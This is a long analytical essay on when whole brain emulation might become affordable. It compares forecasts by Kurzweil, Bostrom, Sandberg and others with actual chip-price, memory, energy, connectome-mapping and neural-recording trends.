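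Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over. His Scientific American article *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008) describes planned "computing cubes" with thousands of layers of circuits and moves the date when $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain to around 2020. Logic circuits with thousands of layers have not appeared. Matrix units and shorter number formats kept the price of AI arithmetic falling, but the amount a dollar buys has doubled only about every 1.7 years since 2023, and it grew even more slowly in the 2010s.

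### Supercomputers kept to the schedule

Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. Reaching 10^14 takes about six doublings, and 10^17 takes 16. He assumed each doubling would take 12 or 18 months. He also warned that AI researchers might wait up to another decade for access to such machines, depending on their funding.

Hardware met both requirements on time. A postscript from 2005 reports that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second. According to *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, Frontier, the fastest supercomputer in 2023, performed 1.685 × 10^18. From the 1997 machine to Frontier, speed doubled 20 times in about 25 years, or once every 15 months, halfway between the two doubling times Bostrom assumed. At a steady rate, it would have passed 10^17 in about 2018.

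The speed of the largest computer is a poor guide to prices, however, because its builders can also make it faster by spending more and adding processors. In a postscript from 2000, Bostrom wrote that the relevant measure was how much computing a fixed sum, such as $100 million, would buy. He also proposed using "Moore's law" to mean growth in computing power per dollar. Density and speed had risen together until then, but he thought they might stop doing so. He also thought past growth was of little use for predicting more than about 15 years ahead.

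Estimates of the computing power needed to simulate a brain turned out to be less stable than the hardware trend. The 2005 postscript to Bostrom's paper discusses Blue Brain, a Swiss project that was starting to build detailed models of neurons. Simulating a whole brain in the same detail would take about 2 × 10^19 operations per second, 200 times Bostrom's upper figure. At one doubling every 15 months, that difference alone adds about ten years to the forecast.

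### One requirement, two price trends

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom gave two dates for when computers could simulate a human brain at each level of detail. The first assumed that the floating-point speed per dollar of ordinary computers would keep growing tenfold every 6.4 years. The second assumed that the world's 500 fastest supercomputers would keep getting ten times faster every 3.7 years. The published table labels both as dates for a $1 million machine.

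The supercomputer dates contain an error. They start from the speed of Roadrunner, a machine at Los Alamos that had just reached 10^15 FLOP/s, but Roadrunner cost about $100 million. At the same price per FLOP/s, $1 million would have bought only about 10^13 FLOP/s. The last column uses the appendix's formula for speed per dollar, which starts from the correct price.

| Level of detail | FLOP/s | Ordinary computers | Supercomputers, as published | Supercomputers, at Roadrunner's price |
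|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | 10^18 | 2042 | 2019 | 2026 |
| Electrophysiology | 10^22 | 2068 | 2033 | 2041 |
| Metabolome | 10^25 | 2087 | 2044 | 2052 |

In the roadmap's published figures, the choice of trend moves the date for a spiking network by 23 years and the date for the metabolome by 43. Correcting the starting price reduces these differences to 16 and 35 years. The pricing error is clear from the roadmap's adjustment for larger budgets. For a $1 billion project, the roadmap subtracts 11.1 years from the supercomputer dates, which puts the spiking network in 2008. At Roadrunner's price, $1 billion in 2008 bought about 10^16 FLOP/s, a hundredth of what the spiking network requires.

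At the end of 2025, $1 million bought AI chips with a peak speed of 7 to 9 × 10^16 operations per second at 16 bits, not counting the price of servers and networking. That was 11 to 14 times too slow for the spiking network, six years after the forecast date of 2019. The world's fastest computer reached the required speed only a few years after 2019, but it costs far more than $1 million.

| What $1 million buys at the end of 2025 | Operations per second |
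|---|---|
| Forecast from supercomputers, at Roadrunner's price | 7 × 10^17 |
| Forecast from ordinary computers | 2 × 10^15 |
| AI chips, 16-bit matrix arithmetic | 7–9 × 10^16 |
| GB300 chips, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic | 2 × 10^15 |

The result falls between the two forecasts for 16-bit arithmetic and almost exactly matches the slower one for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on the GB300. The forecasts are in 2007 dollars, and adjusting for inflation would raise the last two rows by about half, which changes the comparison little. So whether the slower trend looks too pessimistic depends mostly on what numerical precision a brain model can use.

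The slower trend also held up well for the mouse. Sandberg and Bostrom expected a mouse brain model to become affordable 19 years before a human one, which on this trend means 2023 for a spiking network model. By the end of 2025, $1 million bought about twice the 10^15 FLOP/s needed, in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

The memory forecast in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008) did not hold up for AI chips. It assumed that memory per dollar would grow tenfold every 4.8 years, so that by 2019 $1 million would buy the 8,000 terabytes needed for a spiking neural network model of a human brain. At the end of 2025, about $1 million worth of GB300s came with roughly seven terabytes of fast memory. The roadmap anticipated part of the problem. In its data, memory access took nearly 19 years to become ten times faster, and it suggested dividing an emulation among many processors that each have their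 own memory.

Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if electrophysiological models are detailed enough. On the slower hardware trend, meeting that date requires a budget of $1 billion, which moves the estimate from 2068 to 2049.

### The price of a simulated hour

Grace priced computing by the hour to compare it with wages. At 2015 prices, the spiking network would have cost about $100,000 an hour, the electrophysiological model $1 billion and the metabolome model $1 trillion. If prices fell tenfold every four years, these costs would drop to $100 an hour in 2027, 2043 and 2055.

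By the estimates given earlier, a B300 costs $2.26 to $3.00 an hour. Running the spiking network would take about 440 of these chips at their peak 16-bit speed, or $1,000 to $1,300 an hour. That is far below the 2015 figure of $100,000 an hour, but the forecast trend would have reached about $220 by late 2025. Part of the gap may be because the newer figure includes electricity and other operating costs, while the 2015 figure matches the purchase price of hardware spread over three years.

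With ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, running the same model on Blackwell Ultra chips would cost about $28,000 to $38,000 an hour, about a third of the 2015 price. Even with 16-bit arithmetic, the price would have to fall another tenfold within about two years to meet the 2027 date.

Grace estimates that hardware meeting Moravec's much lower requirement had become cheaper than a $100-an-hour worker by about 2009. Machines that could do such a worker's job did not follow immediately, so cheap hardware was not enough by itself.

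### A model that changes only the hardware curve

Each of these forecasts assumes one requirement or a short list of requirements, and none includes the time needed to scan a brain and interpret the scan. In 2014 Sandberg combined all of these factors in a Monte Carlo model, which draws the uncertain quantities at random many times and counts the outcomes. He ran it with three versions of the hardware trend and kept the other assumptions the same.

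Each run draws a level of detail, usually within about one level of electrophysiology, and looks up how much computation it requires. It then draws a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with each factor of ten equally likely. For the price trend, the model picks a random sample of historical computers and fits a curve to them, so both the growth rate and the eventual ceiling vary between runs. Hardware arrives in the first year that satisfies

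**budget × speed per dollar ≥ speed required**

A serious scanning effort begins at a random time within 30 years of 2014. Scanning typically succeeds about ten years later, with a standard deviation of ten years. The knowledge needed to turn a scan into a working model starts from the same date but has a standard deviation of 30 years, because Sandberg considered it the hardest part to predict. Emulation then arrives at

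**the latest of (hardware date, scanning date, neuroscience date)**

The main version fits an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off, to Koh and Magee's data. Sandberg generated 100,000 runs for this version. A second version fits the same kind of curve to Nordhaus's data, and a third uses a pure exponential, which never levels off.

| Hardware curve | Median arrival, successful runs | Middle half of successful runs | Runs that never succeed | Last to arrive |
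|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-shaped, Koh and Magee's data | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 20% | Hardware 56%, neuroscience 35%, scanning 8% |
| S-shaped, Nordhaus's data | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 51% | Neuroscience 51%, hardware 32%, scanning 17% |
| Pure exponential | 2115 | 2101–2129 | None, given enough time | Usually hardware |

The curves with a ceiling surprisingly give earlier dates than the one without, because an S-shaped curve can follow a recent speed-up, while an exponential has only one growth rate for the whole period. Suppose, with invented numbers, that speed per dollar grew tenfold every ten years for 80 years and then tenfold every four years for 20. That makes 13 factors of ten in a century, or one every 7.7 years. If emulation needs nine more factors of ten, an exponential at the average pace takes 69 years. An S-shaped curve that continues at the recent pace takes 36, provided it levels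 off later than that. A fitted exponential would also tend to run below the newest data points, which makes its forecast date later still.

Sandberg's S-shaped curves follow a speed-up after 2000 that did not last. After 2015, speed per dollar on graphics processors grew at a rate of about tenfold every 12 years. Growth has since picked up but remains slower than in the 1990s. Other things being equal, the hardware dates behind the 2064 and 2059 results are therefore probably too early.

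The 2059 result looks more optimistic than it is, because the median leaves out runs that never succeed. Only about 25% of all runs succeed by 2059 with Nordhaus's data, and more than half never do, whereas 40% succeed by 2064 with Koh and Magee's data. Nordhaus's data produce a much lower ceiling, so the runs that need the most computation fail instead of succeeding late. Leaving them out makes the median earlier and probably also explains why hardware is less often the last obstacle in that version.

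The ceilings are somewhat suspect. With Koh and Magee's data, the median run reaches 7.7 × 10^20 MIPS per dollar by 2100, about 10^16 times what a dollar bought in AI chips at the end of 2025. If each instruction erased a single bit at the Landauer limit, a dollar's worth of hardware would use about 2.3 megawatts. The top of the 90% range is 3 × 10^46 MIPS per dollar, which exceeds the ultimate physical limit that Sandberg cites, about 10^50 bits per second per kilogram, unless a dollar buys hundreds of kilograms of computer. The median ceiling from Nordhaus's data is only about 100,000 times the late-2025 level, using the roadmap's conversion between units.

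### How many copies could run at once?

The model also estimates how many emulations $1 million could run when the first one arrives. Sandberg chose that sum because he thought emulations would become competitive with human workers at roughly that price. If hardware is the last requirement to be met, the first emulation arrives as soon as a project with a budget of $1 million to $1 billion can afford to run one, so $1 million would cover between a thousandth of an emulation and one.

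If scanning or neuroscience arrives last, hardware keeps getting cheaper in the meantime. The number of copies is most often below 1,000, but it reaches several billion in the top quarter of outcomes and 10^16 in the top tenth. Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take these extremes. The energy required makes the largest ones implausible with conventional computing. If each copy needed 10^18 operations per second and erased one bit per operation at the Landauer limit, 10^16 copies would use 30 terawatts, about twice the world's total energy use in 2021.

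Which technology arrives last would also affect how much warning society gets. If hardware comes last, researchers will already have emulated smaller animals, and people will be able to see a human emulation coming for years. If neuroscience comes last, the breakthrough could be sudden, after a long period of no apparent progress. If scanning comes last, many emulations might be copies of the few brains scanned by then.

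### Weaknesses of the model

Sandberg describes the model as little more than a combination of his own guesses and advises readers to be very skeptical of its predictions. He did not base the budgets on research funding data, and he recommends updating the price trend with newer processors. Progress in scanning and progress in neuroscience would probably speed each other up, but the model leaves out this feedback. It also ignores energy costs and requires emulations to run in real time, although a project that accepted a slower emulation could start sooner. The model assumes that brain emulation is possible, so the failures in the table come only from hardware.

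Another weakness is that Sandberg left out memory, because he expected machines to have enough of it many years before they were fast enough. Since then, arithmetic speed has grown faster than memory, at least in AI chips, so a date for sufficient hardware based only on speed could be too early.

The paper may also contain a unit error, which would have the opposite effect. It equates simulating the proteome with roughly 10^27 MIPS, or 10^33 instructions per second, but the roadmap that supplies its requirements gives 10^26 FLOP/s for that level. The error may be only in the text. If the model also treated FLOP/s as MIPS, its requirements would be a million times too high. A millionfold improvement takes about 44 years even at 37% a year, the fastest growth that Koh and Magee found, so correcting the error would move the exponential version's date for sufficient hardware from 2115 to around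 2070.

The starting date for research now looks optimistic. Twelve of the 30 possible starting years have passed, so about 40% of the runs assume that an industrial-scale scanning effort has already begun. Schons writes that only a few hundred researchers worldwide work on brain emulation and calls for a concerted effort to industrialize the work, which suggests that no effort on that scale has begun.

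### Forecasts that wait for biological data

More recent forecasts rely more on what researchers know about the brain. Igarashi (2025), in *Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations*, extended trends in supercomputers, cell-type classification, the mapping of connections and the recording of neural activity. The paper projects a cellular-level simulation of a whole mouse brain around 2034, a marmoset brain around 2044 and a human brain probably later, but gives no budget for them.

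Igarashi writes that nobody had simulated a whole human brain by 2024, and attributes the delay to a lack of both computing power and measurements. The Fudan group had already run 86 billion simplified neurons by then, so the forecast seems to require a model closer to the biology.

For the mouse, measurements now look like a larger problem than hardware. Igarashi also co-authored the 2025 mouse cortex simulation (University of Electro-Communications, 2025). A whole mouse brain has about seven times as many neurons as that model. Arkhipov told GeekWire that detailed simulations of larger brains might be possible "sooner than previously expected".

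An earlier forecast based only on hardware has come true. *Large-Scale Simulation of a Layered Cortical Sheet of Spiking Network Model*, from 2019, described a simulation of 6 billion neurons on Japan's K computer and predicted that the supercomputers of the 2020s, about 100 times faster, would be able to run spiking models of the whole human brain. Supercomputers have since run such models, but with simplified neurons and mostly random connections.

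Neuroscientists expect emulation to take much longer than these simulations. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 of them in 2024 for *What are memories made of?* (2025). The median respondent expected an emulation of the roundworm *C. elegans* around 2045, a mouse around 2065 and a human around 2125. Only 7% to 12% of the people contacted responded, so the sample may not represent the field. The respondents also disagreed about which physical details store memories.

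The worm has only 302 neurons, so the price of computing can hardly explain a date as late as 2045. If the median date for humans is also right, affordable hardware would probably arrive before then, even on the slowest of Sandberg's three curves.

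## How much do different cost trends change the date and the price today?

If speed per dollar kept growing as it has since 2023, $1 million would buy enough AI chips to run a spiking network model of a human brain in 2032, and a model that includes the brain's small molecules in 2072. At the slower pace of the 2010s, the dates would be 2038 and 2122. At late-2025 prices, the chips would cost about $11 million for the first model and $114 trillion for the second. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, because the dates assume constant growth for decades and both the dates and the prices count only chips running at peak speed.

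### The affordability formula

The formula is the same one that the earlier forecasts used, written in terms of speed per dollar:

**years until affordable = log₁₀[speed required ÷ (speed per dollar now × budget)] ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year**

Epoch AI estimates that $1 million bought about 8.75 × 10^16 operations per second on 16-bit numbers at the end of 2025. The spiking network needs 10^18, which is 11.4 times as much. At the trend since 2023, a tenfold gain every 5.8 years, $1 million would buy that much about six years later.

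The table repeats this calculation for three levels of detail and three trends. The 7.7-year trend is Sandberg and Bostrom's long-run fit, which AI Impacts also uses. AI Impacts measured the 12-year trend on graphics processors for 2011–2017.

| Level of detail | FLOP/s | Tenfold every 5.8 years | Tenfold every 7.7 years | Tenfold every 12 years | No further fall: budget needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
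| Spiking network | 10^18 | 6 years (2032) | 8 years (2034) | 13 years (2038) | $11 million |
| Electrophysiology | 10^22 | 29 years (2055) | 39 years (2064) | 61 years (2086) | $114 billion |
| Metabolome | 10^25 | 47 years (2072) | 62 years (2088) | 97 years (2122) | $114 trillion |

All three trends start from the same price, so choosing between them changes only the date. The choice of level changes today's price by a factor of ten million. The electrophysiological model would cost $114 billion, slightly more than the roughly $111 billion that buyers spent on AI chips in the second half of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. The metabolome model would cost $114 trillion, about what the world economy produces in a year.

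Even the recent trend is uncertain, and the ends of Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval put the electrophysiological model 23 or 38 years away. The choice of chip has a smaller effect. The spiking network is about four years away with Google's TPU v6e at Google's own cost, and about eight with the H100. Servers and networking roughly double the cost of the machine, which adds two to four years at every level, depending on the trend.

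### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table starts from the 5.8-year trend and a $1 million budget and changes one input in each row.

| Change | Spiking network | Electrophysiology | Metabolome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 years | 29 years | 47 years |
| Tenfold every 12 years instead of 5.8 | 13 years | 61 years | 97 years |
| $1 billion budget | Affordable now | 12 years | 29 years |
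| Program reaches 1% of peak speed | 18 years | 41 years | 58 years |
| Simulation runs at a hundredth of normal speed | Affordable now | 18 years | 35 years |
| Trend stops at the end of 2035 | 6 years | Never; chips cost $2.2 billion | Never; chips cost $2.2 trillion |

A hundredfold loss of efficiency adds the same 12 years at every level, because it adds two orders of magnitude to the gap. A slower trend lengthens the wait in proportion to its original length, so it adds more years than the loss of efficiency once the original gap exceeds about 75-fold. The loss of efficiency therefore causes the longer delay for the spiking network, whose gap is only 11-fold, and the slower trend does for the two more detailed models.

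The 1% row is probably too pessimistic for the spiking network. The measured figure of about 1% of peak speed comes from an event-driven program, and such a program needs only about 10^16 operations per simulated second. At 1% of peak, that requires a rated speed of 10^18 operations per second, the same as in the first row.

Memory is a more serious obstacle for this model. A million dollars' worth of GB300 chips comes with about seven terabytes of fast memory, and the network needs 8,000, a gap of 3.1 orders of magnitude. At the measured pace for memory per dollar, tenfold every 27 years, the same formula gives a wait of more than 80 years, or 60 to 70 after adjusting for inflation. Buying the required memory today would cost about $1.1 billion. Schons similarly estimates that a human brain model with the simplest possible neurons would need 20,000 GPUs, which would cost $800 million at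 $40,000 each. Cheaper kinds of memory would lower the price but reduce speed.

For the electrophysiological model, the largest uncertainty is whether the trend lasts. If it stopped at the end of 2035, speed per dollar would have risen 53-fold, but running the model on a budget of $1 million requires a 114,000-fold rise. An early stop is plausible, since the savings available without smaller transistors came to only about a hundredfold in total. Each tenfold increase in the budget brings the date forward by almost six years on the recent trend and 12 years on the slowest.

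No single change in the table makes the metabolome model affordable within 25 years. Its price would have to fall 114-million-fold, and Ajeya Cotra expected prices to level off after a millionfold fall. Reducing the computation required would help more than any plausible change in the price trend. For example, if chemical concentrations need only 100 updates a second, the model needs roughly as much computation as the electrophysiological model and becomes affordable 17 years sooner on the fastest trend and 36 years sooner on the slowest.

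Running the simulation at a hundredth of normal speed brings the date forward, but one simulated day then takes more than three months. That may be acceptable for research, though a slow emulation would be of little use for conversation or paid work. According to Schons, the Fudan group's human-scale run covered about five minutes of brain activity. At the reported 1/120 of normal speed, that would have taken ten hours.

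### When electricity costs more than the chips

Some of the dates in the first table are for machines that would be too expensive to run. On the fastest trend, $1 million would buy chips for the electrophysiological model in 2055, but by then conventional chips would probably have reached their limit of energy efficiency. At the central estimate of that limit, the model would draw 34 megawatts, and its electricity would cost about $30 million a year at current prices, 30 times the price of the chips. For the metabolome model in 2072, the electricity would cost $30 billion a year.

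Chip prices therefore stop mattering much well before these dates. Spread over the life of the equipment, chips cost about 24% of their purchase price per year. At the efficiency limit, this yearly cost equals the cost of electricity when chips for the electrophysiological model cost $124 million, which happens around 2043 on the 5.8-year trend and around 2061 on the 12-year trend. After that, even free chips would save less than half the total. These two years are the same for every level of detail, because chip and electricity costs both scale with the number of operations.

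The spiking network becomes affordable before then on all three trends, so the price of chips still matters for that model. At current efficiency, its arithmetic would use about $440,000 of electricity a year. At the same efficiency, the metabolome model would need more electricity than the world generates, so it could not run even if the chips were free.

### What happens if brain data come last?

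An emulation needs more than affordable hardware, and forecasts of AI raise a similar problem. Several writers, including Moravec, had argued that computers would soon exceed the brain's processing power cheaply, that the software would follow within two decades, and that human-level AI would therefore probably arrive before 2060. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) considered what would follow if the software took much longer.

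Sandberg summarized their answer in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). If hardware is the last requirement met, the first human-level AI will appear as soon as the best-funded projects can afford to run it. They will have little computing power to spare for copies, and further growth will depend on new hardware. If software comes last, hardware will have kept improving in the meantime, so whoever completes the software can run many copies at once, or faster and larger versions. Sandberg calls this surplus computing power a "hardware overhang". Salamon (2011) likewise wrote that by the time the software is ready, hardware might be able to run AI far faster than human thought.

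Shulman and Sandberg concluded that human-level AI would arrive fairly gradually if it came early and suddenly if it came late, and that it is hard to argue consistently for an arrival that is both late and gradual. Sandberg added that the argument also applies to brain emulation if neuroscience is the slowest part. He suggested, as one response, working harder on scanning and neuroscience now so that emulation arrives while hardware is still scarce.

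The evidence for the AI half of this argument is weaker now than it was in 2010. That year, Sandberg pointed out that a billionfold increase in hardware capacity since 1970 had not made AI correspondingly more intelligent, and inferred that rare insights were the bottleneck. Since then, larger training runs have driven much of AI's progress. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The argument is stronger for emulation, because emulation also requires slicing brain tissue and recording from living neurons, work that extra chips cannot replace.

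The formula gives a rough size for the surplus. If hardware becomes affordable some years before the brain data are ready, then

**copies for the same budget = 10^(years of waiting ÷ years per factor of ten)**

If the data for a spiking network were complete at the end of 2047, a million dollars would buy enough peak speed for about 540 copies on the 5.8-year trend, 63 on the 7.7-year trend and six on the 12-year trend. If the fastest trend stopped at the end of 2035, the number would stay at four or five however late the data arrived. So a late breakthrough produces a large surplus only if prices keep falling until it happens. These counts leave out memory requirements, which would reduce them sharply on today's kind of AI chip.

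Spare hardware is easier to use for running more copies of a model than for running one copy faster. If a model advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds and runs a thousand times faster than a living brain, each step has to finish in a tenth of a microsecond, during which light travels 30 meters. Distant parts of a machine that fills a large building could not exchange signals at every step. Long connections in the brain have delays too, so distant parts of the model could wait several steps for each other's spikes. That would loosen the limit, but separate copies avoid it entirely.

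### How far have scanning and recording come?

For about forty years, computers have had more than enough power to simulate the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans*. The worm's first wiring diagram appeared in 1986, and Schons estimates that a single computer chip of the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, more than six times as many as the worm has. There is still no working emulation, partly because researchers have never recorded all of the worm's neurons at once. The best recordings cover about half of them when the worm is held still. They cover less than a third when it moves, because it bends and swings its head too fast for current tracking software.

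Researchers have since mapped the wiring of much larger nervous systems. Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* covers the brain and nerve cord of a single male fruit fly. It includes all 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. In 2024, a group at UC Berkeley used an earlier map of about 140,000 neurons to build a model that reproduced the fly's response to sugar and some feeding and grooming. Schons notes that most of the virtual brain was silenced to keep it from interfering with feeding, and that the model could not fly, learn or court a mate. Ordinary gaming hardware can run a network of this size, so a shortage of computing power does not explain these limits.

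A simple model of a mouse brain would need only about 20 GPUs, which cost less than $1 million, but researchers have no complete wiring map of a mouse brain. In 2023 a report for the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, estimated that imaging the whole brain would cost $200–300 million. It estimated another $7–21 billion for human proofreaders to correct places where software had split one neuron into pieces or merged two together. Google's PATHFINDER, an AI system for tracing neurons, has since cut the human work about 80-fold, which would lower the Wellcome proofreading estimate to roughly $90–260 million. In an essay, Schons now sees a path to mapping the mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, but elsewhere in it gives the cost of the first map as a few hundred million.

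Mapping a human brain is far more expensive. Proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron in rodents, and Schons calculates that a complete human map would have to cost one cent per neuron to fit a budget of $1 billion. An 80-fold saving would reduce the $1,000 to $12.50, which is close to the $10 needed for a billion-dollar mouse map but 1,250 times too high for a human one. At current equipment costs, Schons estimates that the first human map would cost about $100 billion and later ones tens of billions each.

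Funding for this work is also vulnerable. The US government canceled two grants totaling more than $4 million for mapping more of the mouse brain, according to The Transmitter's *Multisite connectome teams lose federal funding as result of Harvard cuts*. That is a small sum compared with the cost of a complete map, but the grants supported tools meant to prepare for mapping a human brain.

Recording neural activity lags further behind. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method has captured individual spikes from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Optical methods can follow about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, but they detect calcium, which changes too slowly to show every spike. Methods that show single spikes reach tens of thousands of neurons. Even a complete recording might not determine a model's parameters, because different parameters can produce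 the same activity. Researchers would also have to stimulate or silence particular neurons and observe the effects.

According to Schons, researchers in the 1980s could sample about five neurons 200 times a second, or 1,000 measurements a second. They can now sample a million neurons 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements a second. Schons rounds this improvement to a thousandfold, but the figures give 20,000-fold. Sampling every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would take 17.2 trillion measurements a second, 860,000 times the current rate. If recording kept improving at the pace of the past forty years, it would reach that rate in about 55 years, around 2080. That date is optimistic because today's optical methods cannot image neurons deep in a brain and the surgery damages tissue.

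Human recordings are much coarser. The Stanford Digital Brain Project plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). That is about 140 hours per person. The project will use magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood flow and oxygen, and magnetoencephalography, which measures magnetic fields outside the head. Neither can distinguish individual neurons, so the data cannot supply the parameters of an emulation, although the resulting model may predict brain scans well.

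One alternative is to learn the rules that link a neuron's structure and chemistry to its behavior, then apply them to brains that nobody can fully record. This requires several kinds of data from the same cells. In June 2026, *全球首次！我国科学家实现单神经元三模态完整解析* in People's Daily Online reported that Chinese scientists had measured gene activity, shape and function together in single neurons, where researchers previously had to measure them separately. On a larger scale, a team from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded the activity of 70,000 neurons in a young zebrafish and then scanned the same animal's brain. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019. Schons considers inferring activity from structure promising but still speculative.

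Given these obstacles, Schons expects a convincing emulation of a small brain, such as a fruit fly's, within three to eight years. The first mouse emulation would follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and the first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. The human estimate seems to assume cheaper scanning, since the wiring map alone would cost about $100 billion today. Schons warns that costs could easily be ten times higher and that the first human emulation could come 20 to 50 years later than estimated. Neuroscientists in the survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and co-authors were more pessimistic, with a median date of about 2125.

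### When would hardware come last?

If an emulation needs a lot of detail, the hardware could take longer than the brain data, even if the data take until the late 2040s. The table shows what the chips for one real-time emulation would cost at the end of 2047.

| Level of detail | Tenfold every 5.8 years | Tenfold every 7.7 years | Tenfold every 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | $1,800 | $16,000 | $170,000 |
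| Electrophysiology | $18 million | $160 million | $1.7 billion |
| Metabolome | $18 billion | $160 billion | $1.7 trillion |

A project that had spent tens of billions of dollars on brain data could afford the chips for the electrophysiological model on any of these trends, unless the program ran very inefficiently. At 1% of peak speed, the chips would cost between $1.8 billion and $170 billion, so the trend would determine whether hardware delayed the project. For the metabolome model, the chips would cost about as much as the rest of the project on the fastest trend and far more on the other two. Hardware would then probably be the last requirement to be met, as it was in 56% of successful runs in the main version of Sandberg's Monte Carlo model.

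If an emulation needs 10^25 FLOP/s and computing prices fall slowly, it arrives late and there is still no surplus hardware. The first project can afford one copy, perhaps running slowly, and the number of copies grows only as fast as the supply of chips and power stations permits. This case is an exception to Shulman and Sandberg's claim that a late arrival is unlikely to be gradual.

Hardware could also delay neuroscience itself, because researchers may need to run very detailed models to learn which details they can leave out. Modeling small animals reduces this problem. If each neuron needs as much computation as a human neuron does in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, an electrophysiological model of the fruit fly needs about $190,000 worth of chips at late-2025 prices. A metabolome model of the fly needs $190 million, but one of the roundworm needs only about $350,000. These figures assume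 the chips run at peak speed, which makes them too low, but they probably also overstate the computation, because these animals' neurons have fewer synapses than human ones. Research groups can therefore already afford to test whether a model of a worm needs to include its chemistry, provided they can get the data.

### Could AI change the trend?

In the short run, demand for AI raises chip prices by letting Nvidia charge high margins and TSMC raise its prices. Over longer periods, it may lower costs as manufacturers produce more chips and gain experience. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Dividing this by the 1.49-fold yearly growth in speed per dollar suggests that spending on these chips has grown by almost 70% a year.

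Suppose that prices fall only because of experience, and that experience depends on the total computing power sold. The growth rate of speed per dollar is then proportional to the growth rate of spending. If spending growth slowed from almost 70% to 30% a year, which halves the logarithmic rate, a tenfold gain would take 11.6 years instead of 5.8, close to the slow trend measured for 2011–2017. This assumption is extreme, since design improvements and the passage of time also matter, but it shows how much the fastest column could depend on the AI boom continuing.

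AI could also speed up chip design. Epoch AI's price data don't separate its contribution from other causes, so we can only assume its effect for now. If AI doubled the rate at which speed per dollar grows, the waits in the fastest column would halve to 3, 15 and 23 years. But better design does not remove the limits on conventional chips. If only a hundredfold saving remains, the doubled rate would use it up in about six years instead of 12, and the electrophysiological model would still cost more than $1 billion.

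Schons doubts that AI will shorten the biological work as much. PATHFINDER shows how quickly software can remove a bottleneck, but other steps depend on how long chemicals take to act on tissue, the number of microscopes and researchers' practical skill. Emulation also requires dozens of steps in sequence, so speeding up a few may not shorten the whole process by much. If AI speeds up chip design more than laboratory work, hardware will become affordable longer before the brain data is available, and more copies could run when the first emulation is ready.
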